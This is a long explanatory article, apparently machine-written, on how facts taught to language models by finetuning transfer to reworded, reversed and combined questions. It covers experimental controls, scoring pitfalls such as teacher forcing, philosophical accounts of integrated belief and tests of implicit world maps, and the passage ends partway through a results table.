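# How far newly learned associations transfer in language models, and what this shows about integrated knowledge

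## Learned associations and how their transfer is measured

Learned associations transfer to the extent that a language model can use a fact from its training text when a prompt calls for that fact in a new way. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers can train a model on a new sentence until it completes the sentence correctly every time, then find that it fails a plain question about the same fact, or cannot name the subject when given everything else. Training on a narrow subject also sometimes changes a model's behaviour far outside that subject. Researchers study both results to learn whether training builds connected knowledge or a collection of separate links from cues to responses. The answer matters to people who train models on corrections or safety rules, because they want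 the lesson to hold in situations that no training text described.

### From next-token prediction to a learned fact

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. This long calculation uses fixed numbers called weights. A small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and a large one has many billions. To write, the model adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

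Training sets the weights. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the usual loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the weights together. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. After each batch of text, the training program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in every weight (the gradient) and moves each weight a short step in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

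Suppose a model is trained on the invented sentence "The antidote to karsil venom is dovamine", with *dovamine* treated as a single token for simplicity. If the model initially gives that token probability 0.0001 after the first six words, the loss on it is −ln 0.0001, or about 9.2. A few dozen updates later, the probability might be 0.9 and the loss about 0.1. The loss doesn't depend on how the model answers "What does dovamine treat?", so if that answer also improves, it is because the same weights happen to serve both prompts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, call the gradient update "myopic" because training on "A is B" rewards predicting B from A, regardless of any later need to predict A from B.

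In pretraining, developers run this procedure on an enormous body of text. Finetuning then continues it on a smaller, chosen set. Its updates alter the same weights that store everything else the model has learned. Knowledge editing instead changes one chosen fact, often by computing a direct, local change to the weights. Much of what researchers know about bad measurement comes from tests of these editing methods.

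Most experiments write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An example is (Daphne Barrington, directed, A Journey Through Time), where both the person and the work are invented. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes the triple as a standard abstraction in knowledge graphs, which are databases such as Wikidata that store facts as labelled links between entities. Testers can generate many prompts from one fact by hiding one slot of its triple or linking it to another triple that shares an entity. They can also compare a model with a database, which can use a stored triple to look up either entity from the other.

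Some facts need many slots to be stated accurately. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the results of cancer trials, and each fact in it needs six slots: two treatments, the relation between them, the disease, the clinical context and the outcome measured. Without the outcome, the statement may be false.

A model can also answer from a fact it never learned, if the fact is in the prompt. It can use that fact only while it is reading the prompt, whereas knowledge in the weights persists from one conversation to the next. Testers can't look up knowledge in the weights directly, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour or from measurements of its internal calculations. They can compare the two sources of knowledge by asking the same model the same question twice, once after training it on the fact and once with the fact written above the question.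 The gap between the two scores is among the most useful measurements in this field.

### The parts of a transfer experiment

These experiments begin with facts that the model cannot already know. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, generated 2,000 pairs of fictional countries and capitals and made sure that none was a real pair. This is harder to ensure with longer texts, because a model can guess some answers about an invented event from common sense. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, had GPT-4o write documents about made-up events and questions about them. They then asked GPT-4o each question twice, once with the document and once without it ("blind"). Their multiple-choice tests use only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer blind.

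Researchers can instead use real facts, provided they are recent. Thede and colleagues tested 283 trial results from 2025 onward, which the models probably had not seen in pretraining. Real facts are connected to other things the model knows, while an invented capital of an invented country is connected to almost nothing. This isolation makes results on invented facts cleaner, but somewhat less like ordinary learning. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that models may generalise differently about synthetic facts.

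Next, the tester fixes and records the form of the training texts. Jang and colleagues train models first on ways of asking and then on the facts themselves. Each target fact appears only as "The capital of X is Y", repeated about eleven times and scattered through Wikipedia text. The mixture of training text can matter as much as the wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept fictional documents to 5% of the training text because at 50% or 100% the models appeared to memorise them word for word, with no observable period in which they also improved on related documents. If associations fail to transfer under such training conditions, the conditions themselves might be the cause.

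The tester then writes prompts that the training texts did not contain, at increasing distance from them. Five distances cover most of the literature:

- **Same wording:** the opening of the trained sentence, for the model to complete.
- **New wording:** a paraphrase, a question or a list entry with the same cue and the same answer.
- **Reverse direction:** the old answer as the cue, with the old subject as the answer.
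- **Combination:** a question that needs the new fact and another one. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, models learn a link from A to B and a link from B to C, and the test asks for C given A.
- **Practical consequence:** a task in which the fact ought to change what the model recommends or predicts, although the prompt does not ask for the fact.

MedKIT uses a similar ladder of tests. Averaged over three finetuning methods, scores rose by 49 percentage points on the trained comparison, 36 on paraphrases and 19 when the test swapped the two treatments. They stayed near their starting level on open-ended comparison and treatment recommendations. The swapped comparison is an easier test than the reverse direction in the list above, because the model still chooses among "superior", "inferior" and "no difference" and never has to recall a name from the other half of the fact.

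Transfer cannot always be measured on a single scale of "distance" from the inserted fact. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) tests inserted facts with single-step questions, questions that chain several facts, and questions about the causal consequences of an event. With the paper's own method, SYNAPSE, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 87.5% of the single-step questions, 44.2% of the chained ones and 84.3% of the causal ones. The model handled consequences almost as well as direct recall, despite doing much worse when it had to combine facts.

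Tests also differ in how much the model may write before it answers. Jang and colleagues let their models generate six tokens, enough for only the answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, instructed theirs to reason first. If a model writes out a learned fact while reasoning, the remaining steps test whether it can use a fact in its context, rather than one stored only in its weights.

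These scores can count for or against transfer only if the tester first shows that the model learned the trained wording. In one of Jang and colleagues' conditions, the model completed 99.5% of the trained sentences but gave the right capital after "- Capital of X:" 0.0% of the time. The 99.5% is needed to interpret the zero, because a model that learned nothing would also score zero. They apply the same caution when they intervene on the model's internal states. Under their protocol, if an intervention changes accuracy on the trained wording by more than five percentage points in any run, the result is uninterpretable and can't be reported as a failure.

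Training loss is a poor substitute for this check. Davidson and colleagues found that their models could at first neither recognise nor produce a fact, then could only recognise it, and finally could do both. The loss fell steadily throughout, with no visible sign of either change. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got near-zero loss on structured lists of fictional facts, but of all the training texts they tried, those lists led to the least transfer to questions.

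### Controls

The simplest control is to test the model before training. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exact-match score of 18.1% for an unedited model, presumably because some of the "new" answers were real facts it had already encountered in training. An editing method that scores 58.5% on the same test has therefore added about 40 points.

A stricter version trains a second copy of the model on text without the facts, or with only some of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained one copy on ordinary web text alone, and its score did not rise, so the fictional documents had caused the gain. They also left a third of the invented events out of training. Scores on multiple-choice questions about those events rose almost as much as scores on the trained events. The models had learned something about the style of the fictional documents, or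 the documents overlapped more than the researchers intended. Not all of the gain on trained events could therefore be attributed to learning the facts.

Placing the fact in the prompt shows whether the model can do the task. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a statement in one order and asked for it in the other. Models of every size succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, which rules out the explanation that they did not understand the question. In MedKIT, correct evidence in the prompt raised scores by 20 to 50 points across all task types, including those where training had not improved scores.

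A finetuned model tends to produce names it has just seen, so testers also compare the right name with a random wrong name from the same training set. With the 30 invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, a model that answers with a random trained name is right 3.3% of the time. Negated questions serve a related purpose. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) trains an edit on a question and tests it on the opposite question, where the new answer is wrong. A model that still gives the new answer has learned to produce a word when certain other words are nearby, and the paper concludes that this explains most of the apparent gains of current editing methods.

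Learning a new association should leave unrelated facts unchanged. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on single odd texts, one of which linked joy to the colour vermilion. They put the text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight. Afterwards the model gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. They measured this spillover as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. The same ratio on the original text measures memorisation, so it would not detect the spillover.

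Davidson and colleagues invented a drug, Hoibalbali, that cures an invented disease, Blue Striped Axzazari. They asked their models whether Hoibalbali also cures malaria. They also asked which disease penicillin cures, and accepted any answer that did not come from the invented fact. This second test detects spillover but would miss ordinary forgetting, because a wrong answer passes if it is unrelated to the invented fact.

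The last control is to repeat the finetuning, because its results depend partly on chance, such as the order of the training texts. A number called the seed fixes the random choices. These choices affect all the test facts in a run, so 300 facts from one run don't count as 300 independent experiments. Jang and colleagues therefore count runs. They use eight seeds, each once per condition, and take the difference between conditions within each seed. If the conditions were equivalent, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The two-sided probability that all eight differences have the same sign would then be 2/256, or 0.008. This many runs is practical because the model is small, with 410 million weights. Berglund and colleagues used only three runs per model size.

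### Scores and what they leave out

Exact match compares the text that the model generates with the expected answer. It is strict, takes little compute, and comes closest to what a user would see. Its scores also depend on the type of answer. When the order of the prompt matched the training text, the largest model of Berglund and colleagues scored 96.7% on names and 50.0% on descriptions, partly because there are many acceptable ways to phrase a description and only one to write a name. Scores also depend on how well the answer suits the prompt's layout. The model that Jang and colleagues trained only on statements produced correct birth years after a colon 34.4% of the time, against less than 4% for capitals, currencies, populations and founders, because years come more readily after a colon. Someone comparing those relations could mistake this effect of punctuation for a difference in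 how well facts transfer.

Many published exact-match figures come from a procedure called teacher forcing, which makes the test much easier. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes how the evaluator joins the question to the correct answer and has the model predict all the answer's tokens in one pass, each from the correct earlier tokens. Even if the model gets the first word wrong, it predicts the rest as if it had got that word right. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) switched from this procedure to ordinary generation, the scores of every editing method dropped, those of the weaker methods most. In Gu and colleagues' results, one editor fell from 89.9% to 58.5%, and the unedited model from 45.7% to 18.1%. Teacher-forced and freely generated scores are therefore not directly comparable.

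Ranking among candidates tests only whether the model scores the right answer above the others on a fixed list. Jang and colleagues rank each correct capital against all 2,000 capitals by the probability of its first token, so random guessing would succeed once in 2,000 tries on average. Multiple choice works the same way with a short list, so the chance level is much higher, at 25% for four options. A ranking can reveal a fact that the model fails to write out, but it can also overstate the model's ability, because the right capital may rank first on the list even when a word outside the list is more probable than any capital.

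A model may be able to recognise a new answer but not produce it, or the reverse. Davidson and colleagues found that models in all four families they tried learned to verify an invented fact before they could state it. Gu and colleagues found that some edited models wrote the new answer but chose the old one in a multiple-choice question; one wrote "DC Universe" but picked "New Gods". The two results are probably compatible. The model has no earlier answer that conflicts with an invented fact, whereas an edited fact conflicts with an answer from pretraining, and the multiple-choice question lists both. Davidson and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced one invented answer with another by further finetuning. The models stated the new answer but still confirmed both the old and new ones.

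Log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, is the most sensitive of the usual scores. It can detect a link far too weak to appear in generated text, so a reported failure is more convincing when this score also shows no link. Its absolute level means little on its own. In one run of the largest model that Berglund and colleagues tested, the correct name averaged −10.47 and a random name −10.28. In another run of the same model, the averages were −19.49 and −18.79. The correct name did no better than a random one in either run, so the gap of about nine between its two scores is not evidence of a difference in learning.

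The opposite error is to treat any rise in probability as success. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* notes that earlier work counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. A model can pass this test without generating either answer. Gu and colleagues measured a large shift of this kind in models edited with RLEdit, but these models did not stick to the new answer in multiple-choice questions.

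When answers run to sentences or paragraphs, testers usually have a second model judge them. This is hard to avoid in open conversation, such as in tests of how far an implanted claim works like a belief. A judge can accept a synonym that exact match rejects, but it makes its own errors, so testers have to check it against people. Thede and colleagues had two clinicians score 100 responses on the judge's five-point scale. The judge's rank correlation with the clinicians' consensus was 0.83 for open-ended comparisons and 0.64 for treatment recommendations. The judge was off by an average of 0.3 to 0.4 of a point where the clinicians agreed with each other and 1.3 to 1.8 points where they disagreed. A judge adds little when answers are short and distinctive. Davidson and colleagues got much the same accuracies as with a judge by searching the output for the string "Hoibalbali".

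### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a tester makes up 100 venoms and 100 antidotes and finetunes a model on one sentence per pair, such as "The antidote to karsil venom is dovamine." Other training sentences put each antidote in a cabinet of one of four colours, such as "Dovamine is in the red cabinet." The model learns both kinds of sentence. In the practical task, a nurse must choose among four invented drugs, of which only dovamine appears in the training text. The tester also finetunes a control model on the same sentences, with the antidotes shuffled at random among the venoms, and marks its answers against the original pairs. In the last column, the model without finetuning reads the relevant facts in its prompt. All scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five seeds.

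| Test | Prompt | Untrained | Finetuned | Finetuned on shuffled pairs | Facts in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | The antidote to karsil venom is… | 0 | 98 | 1 | 100 |
| New wording | What treats a karsil bite? | 0 | 61 | 1 | 100 |
| Reverse direction | Dovamine is the antidote to… | 0 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Combination | Is the antidote to karsil venom in the red, blue, green or white cabinet? | 25 | 27 | 25 | 94 |
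| Practical consequence | A karsil has bitten a hiker. Which of these four drugs should the nurse fetch? | 25 | 44 | 41 | 90 |
| Unrelated fact | What is the antidote to a paracetamol overdose? | 90 | 71 | 72 | 90 |

The finetuned model learned the sentences and correctly answers about three in five rewordings, but it shows almost no transfer at the three greater distances. Its score on a real medical fact also fell by 19 points.

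Without the two middle controls, the untrained model and the shuffled pairs, the finetuned column makes transfer appear to decline only gradually, with a quarter of the combinations and nearly half of the practical choices correct. Comparison with the untrained model shows that the combinations score is only two points above guessing, while the practical score is 19 points higher than without training. Most of that 19-point gain comes from recognizing a name. A model trained on shuffled pairs, which learned the wrong antidote for nearly every venom, does almost as well because dovamine is the only familiar name among the options. Only three points of the gain are left to attribute to learning the fact itself.

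The column with the facts in the prompt shows whether low scores after finetuning could be due to hard questions. If the untrained model had scored only 30% on the cabinet question with both facts in the prompt, the 27% after finetuning would reflect the question's difficulty and be little evidence about learning. The first row shows that the model learned its training sentences, since it completed 98% of them. If it had completed only 4%, the 1% in reverse would be no evidence of a one-way link. The last row shows that the finetuning that produced the 61% on new wordings also had a drawback.

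An average can also hide variation between runs. The 61% might come from seeds that scored 35, 48, 66, 74 and 82, and a tester with a single run could have published any of those. The 1% in reverse might hide a weak link. If the right venom averaged a log-probability of −5.0 and a random trained venom −8.2, the right one would typically be about 25 times as probable, yet exact match could still be 1%. If the averages were −8.1 and −8.2, there would be almost no link.

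## What it would mean for a model's knowledge to be integrated

A model that completes 98% of its training sentences but fails almost every reversed question has clearly learned something, but whether it has learned a fact, in the way a person knows that Paris is the capital of France, depends on what that kind of knowledge requires. Philosophers studied this question long before language models existed, mostly by asking what separates beliefs from other mental states that carry information. Their answers affect how much we can conclude from a failed transfer test.

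### Stored, retrievable, integrated, believed

People say that a model "knows" a fact in at least four senses. The fact is stored if training encoded it in the weights. It is retrievable if at least one prompt leads the model to produce it or pick it out. It is integrated if the model can use it from any relevant cue, combine it with its other knowledge and act on it consistently. It is believed if the model also treats it as true of the world, and so relies on it even when no story, role or instruction calls for it.

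Each of these can hold without the next. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, discusses speakers who can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical but can't say how they know. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that their minds store the rules of the grammar. Even so, no question will get an untrained speaker to state one. This gap between storing a rule and being able to state it is hard to demonstrate in a language model, because a tester can only try so many prompts and the next one might work.

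Jang and colleagues' model could give capitals in the trained sentence that it could not give in a list entry, so those capitals are retrievable but not integrated. Phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies release, illustrates the last gap. A good model can define phlogiston, name it from a description and work out what the theory predicts for a candle in a sealed jar. It can do all this and still not rely on phlogiston when someone asks for advice on fire safety.

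### Criteria from philosophy

Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint as a minimum condition for thinking about a thing. In the formulation given in *The generality of particular thought*, a subject who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for a reasonable range of G, and that *b* is F, for a reasonable range of *b*. The paper rejects the strong version of this claim and defends a weaker one. In the example of the invented antidote, a model that can represent "dovamine treats karsil venom" should also be able to represent "dovamine treats headaches" and "aspirin treats karsil venom". A link that only produced the trained sentence as a whole would not meet the constraint.

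The constraint, though, concerns which thoughts a subject can have, not which of them it knows to be true. A finetuned model that can't complete "Dovamine is the antidote to…" may still be able to process that sentence when someone supplies the ending. So failures in the reverse direction don't violate the constraint, and a model could fully satisfy it without transferring anything it learned.

Stich's criterion is closer to what transfer tests measure. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. What he calls subdoxastic states, which contribute to beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves, connect to only a few conclusions. Suppose you believe that if *r*, a rule of grammar, is correct, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will probably conclude that he is mistaken if you also believe *r*, but not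 if your language faculty merely stores it. Stich finds the same isolation in an experiment by E. H. Hess, in which men preferred a photograph of a girl whose pupils had been retouched to look larger, but couldn't say what differed. Their minds had registered the larger pupils, but a man who also believed that her earlobes were enlarged would be unlikely to infer that several of her features were enlarged.

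Questions that combine two facts test integration directly. A later post with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who is disposed to judge that a principle holds but not to draw the conclusion about Chomsky from it. Models show this pattern too. The Llama model edited with SYNAPSE did only about half as well on chained questions as on single-step ones. Stich doesn't require perfect integration. People fail to draw many of the inferences open to them, and he sees no reason to assume that every valid inference is psychologically possible. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* goes further, arguing that the states people express in words also meet tests such as inferential integration only imperfectly.

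Work on fragmented belief studies this patchiness. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, adapt a case from David Lewis (1982) in which Andy acts as if Charing Cross Road runs east–west when he walks to Leicester Square, but north–south when he takes the train. No single map accounts for both habits, and uncertainty doesn't explain them either, because it would make him hesitate and he doesn't. Another of their characters, Jack, can answer when asked where Beatrice Ogden lives, but not when asked who lives in her apartment, 23-H. Jack is hypothetical, so his case isn't evidence about human memory, but reversal tests check for the same pattern.

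Elga and Rayo describe such people with an access table. Each row pairs a condition, such as "asked for a name, given an apartment number", with the information available under that condition. They warn against dividing the conditions too finely, because the table would then only list specific dispositions and explain nothing. The table also makes the question about language models fairly precise. If a model's knowledge of the antidote is integrated, one row covers every request for it. If each wording and each direction needs its own row, the table is just a list of dispositions, and "a collection of separate input-output links" fairly describes the model's knowledge.

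They also reject the idea that access under one condition is enough for belief. In their view, it is appropriate to say that a fragmented subject believes something if the table predicts enough of what people expect of someone with that belief. By this standard, belief requires considerable but not complete integration, so the four senses above don't form a strict hierarchy.

### Standards for belief in language models

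Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that behaviour is not enough to attribute beliefs to a model, because a model can't collect on a bet and may have no preferences. They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, which is a pattern in the numbers it computes while reading a sentence, one that marks the sentence as true or false. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a small separate model that uses those numbers to predict whether the sentence is true.

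They set four conditions, each a matter of degree. Accuracy requires the verdicts to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Coherence requires them to respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same pattern to mark truth across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Use requires the model's output to depend on the pattern as one would expect of a belief. Researchers can test this by switching the pattern from true to false mid-computation and checking whether the answers get worse.

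No condition is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that other researchers trained for accuracy. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but only 40% to 60% of the time on data with negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so they weren't detecting truth. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite work in which the pattern for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities, which they call weak evidence against uniformity.

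Some sceptics would deny that a language model has beliefs even if it met these standards. They hold that it can't have beliefs in principle, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, they argue, and people still track the truth in some domains. The reply is sound, but it shows only that models might have beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge.

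The disagreement with Elga and Rayo is harder to resolve, because their access tables are neutral about mechanism. A model could behave consistently in every test but represent truth internally in a different way for each subject. Its access table would be short and simple, so Elga and Rayo could credit it with beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that it would have beliefs in some sense, but without a single belief-like representation. They also concede that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement. Better tools might show that a model meets it after all, so an apparent failure may reflect the limits of current probes as much as the model's organisation. The case for behavioural tests is also stronger than it was in 2024, because models now carry out long tasks in which their assumptions have consequences.

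Coherence is easier to achieve than recall in the reverse direction because the probe reads a complete sentence. A model could mark both "The antidote to karsil venom is dovamine" and "Dovamine is the antidote to karsil venom" as true and still be unable to produce "karsil" when given "dovamine". A model may also produce an answer without treating it as true, so tests of belief depth measure much more than recall.

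### From a failed test to a conclusion

The usual argument from a transfer test is short:

1. If the model's knowledge of this fact were integrated, the model would answer this prompt correctly.
2. It did not.
3. So its knowledge of this fact is not integrated.

The argument is valid, but its main weakness is the first premise, because a model predicts text and may not report what it has inferred. Given "What treats a karsil bite?", a model without training in conversation might continue with a second question, as an exam paper would. That continuation would not show whether the model had inferred the antidote. The control with the fact in the prompt addresses much of this worry, but not all of it, since a name also becomes more likely simply by appearing in the prompt. Comparing log-probabilities helps with the rest. A model that had made the inference but tended not to state it should still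 assign the right name a higher probability than a random one, and Berglund and colleagues' models did not.

It is also unclear how much integrated knowledge has to transfer, because nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. Rayo and Elga argue in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that rationality requires logical competence and frequent trains of thought that bring one's states of mind together, but not logical omniscience. By that standard, it is safe to assume that integrated knowledge will transfer to a question one obvious step from the fact, but much less safe for a question five steps away, particularly if the model has to answer without first writing out a train of thought.

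The second premise depends on the measurements and controls already described. Even if both premises hold, they support only a limited conclusion. On the definition used here, a failure to retrieve a fact counts as a failure to integrate it, but it doesn't show that the fact is missing, or even that the weights hold it as an isolated link. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point about a chess player who overlooks that a move leads to an easy checkmate. The player has the information but fails to access it. Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but still a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* separates two explanations of such failures. The mind may divide its information into separate stores, or it may have trouble processing information that it has not divided.

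When a model fails a question, the cause may likewise be separate storage or faulty processing, and testers can partly distinguish the two. If the model answers correctly after writing out its reasoning, or after practicing the same form of request on other facts, then the fact was available and the processing was at fault. If it still fails with such help, separate storage is more likely, though this doesn't prove it. A result about one fact also doesn't settle how models hold facts in general, especially if that fact was invented.

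Success is harder to interpret than failure. A correct answer doesn't establish that knowledge is integrated, because the model can also answer correctly from a second stored copy of the fact. For example, a model that can name the capital of France and the country whose capital is Paris may have read the fact in both orders and learned each separately. Invented facts help rule this out because the tester controls every sentence in which they appear.

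### How people recall word pairs

Calling a one-way association defective assumes that a better learner would form it in both directions. Psychologists have tested this in people for decades, typically by having them study pairs of unrelated words and then recall one word of each pair when shown the other. Asch and Ebenholtz (1962), in *The Principle of Associative Symmetry*, argued that an association between two items is equally strong in both directions. People often do worse at recalling the first word from the second, but Asch and Ebenholtz attributed this to the second word coming to mind more readily, because people usually practise giving it as a response. They held that the difference should disappear when both words are equally available.

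Equal average recall in both directions could come from a single association or from separate forward and backward links that happen to be equally strong on average. To distinguish these possibilities, Kahana (2002), in *Associative Symmetry and Memory Theory*, tested the same pairs twice, in opposite directions. If the links varied independently, success in one direction would be a poor predictor of success in the other for the same pair. Instead, the two were highly correlated, almost as strongly as when both tests ran in the same direction. This suggests that people store the pair as a unit.

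Tests on models could borrow this design. Suppose that a model recalls 60% of its facts in each direction. If the two directions relied on independent links of equal strength, the model would recall about 36% of the facts in both directions. If it stored each fact as a single two-way record, it would recall close to 60% in both. Most reports give only average scores, which are the same in either case and so can't distinguish them. Some facts are easier than others in both directions, which raises the overlap even between independent links. The overlap should therefore be compared with that between two tests in the same direction, as in Kahana's experiment.

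The human results make it reasonable to expect symmetry for simple pairs, but symmetry isn't a general law of human memory, since people find the alphabet harder to recite backwards than forwards. A person studying a pair also sees both words and can rehearse them in either order, which is more like a model reading a fact in its prompt than training on it. So people are a fair standard for what integrated knowledge can do, but their advantage over models may come partly from how they study.

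### Testing for an implicit map

A city map has much more structure than a single fact, so it gives a better test of whether a model's knowledge is coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Manhattan to show that a model can predict well without having a coherent picture of the city. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and turned taxi rides into sequences of an origin, a destination, and then a compass direction for each move. They trained models from scratch to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under simulated variations in traffic, and one from random walks through the streets.

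By the usual tests, all three models had learned the map. The next turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of journeys outside the training data. The first model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A probe could identify the current intersection from the models' internal states with at least 91% accuracy.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that continues until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without any information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may differ only in which moves are legal much later, so a good test has to compare longer continuations.

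They built two such tests. The compression test gives the model two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test gives it two different situations and checks whether it finds the continuations that are legal in one but not the other. A model allows a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

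| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the model's implied differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model finds. The random-walk model distinguished different places almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. Andy has the same problem with Charing Cross Road, because his picture of the street depends on how he got there.

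The compression score is strict. Two routes to the same place have no real differences, so a single discrepancy in how the model treats them reduces the pair's score to zero. A score of 0.10 means that few pairs were free of discrepancies, but it doesn't measure how large those discrepancies were. Two other results suggest that they mattered. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so scattered errors don't explain the distortion.

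The researchers also tested the models with detours by replacing some proposed turns with the legal turn the model ranked lowest. The model trained on varied traffic completed 96% of its routes without detours, 64% when detours replaced 1% of turns, and only 4% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still completed about half its routes when detours replaced 75% of turns. It had seen many odd routes in training, which may help explain this result, as may a better map. But a model with an accurate map wouldn't need to have practised the detours.

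Language models showed the same gap on puzzles about who sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. When two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often judged further statements differently depending on which set it had been given. These are older models, so their scores are not a measure of current ones, but high accuracy on the trained task is still compatible with an incoherent picture. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result in physics, where models trained on orbits failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to new tasks.

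In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) asked whether integration depends on how a model is trained. They built small artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that lead from one state to another under a hidden rule. For example, if "left" and "right" are inverses and left leads from state 2 to state 1, then right must lead from 1 to 2. They trained models on 95% of the transitions and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the training data and the rule. Models that saw every intermediate state learned 100% of the training transitions but did no better than chance on the others. Larger models and longer training didn't help. When the researchers hid the intermediate states from the input, so that the model had to combine actions internally, accuracy on the unseen transitions averaged 96% for three kinds of rule. It stayed at chance for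 a fourth, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

They found a weaker version of this in pretrained language models finetuned on family relations. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" were about 1% accurate on unseen grandparents. Leaving out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", raised accuracy to 73%. That sentence nearly states the answer, so part of the gain may come from repeating the fact in other words. Detkov and Thomson tested this in an artificial world by removing the equivalent shortcuts, and accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, still well above chance. Neither phrasing taught the models to name a child when given the parent, a relation with several possible answers.

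Even after the successful training, models were less accurate on unseen transitions that required more rounds of inference. Detkov and Thomson counted the rounds each transition required, with later rounds building on the results of earlier ones. Models trained on pairs of actions got 95% of the one-round transitions right, 49% of the two-round ones, 15% of the three-round ones and 5% of the four-round ones. Training on sequences of four actions raised two-round accuracy to 95%. How far a model's knowledge is integrated therefore depends partly on how many steps it had to combine in training.

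## Transfer to new wordings

A model might fail on a rewording, the smallest step away from a trained sentence, for two reasons. Training may have built only a weak link from cue to answer, enough to complete the familiar sentence and nothing else. Or the link may be strong, but the request form (the wording and layout of the question) may fail to trigger it. More repetition should help in the first case but not in the second. Ordinary finetuning makes the two hard to tell apart, because the model learns the fact and the form from the same sentences.

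The second explanation seems to cover many failures in large models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions without that passage, two direct and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33%. Rewording alone accounts for fewer failures than that, because missing one reversed question is enough to make a fact count as unknown. People outside the companies also don't know which wordings of each fact were in the training data, so separating the two explanations properly requires an experiment that controls every training sentence.

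### Teaching the form before the fact

Jang and colleagues ran such an experiment on two copies of their small model, Pythia-410M. In the first stage, they trained both copies on the same 1,000 fictional capitals, using the same amount of text. One copy got only plain statements. The other got five forms: the statement, "Capital of A: B", a question with its answer, a short dialogue and the instruction "Name the capital of A: B". In the second stage, they trained both copies on identical text with 1,000 new capitals, always written as "The capital of X is Y". Any later difference in how the copies retrieve the new capitals must therefore come from the first stage.

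The researchers then asked the model for 300 of the new capitals, using eight forms of the prompt. Only the first form in the table had appeared in either stage. The scores are the percentages of capitals the model generated correctly, averaged over eight seeds.

| Request form | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is… | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is… | 98.7 | 99.8 |
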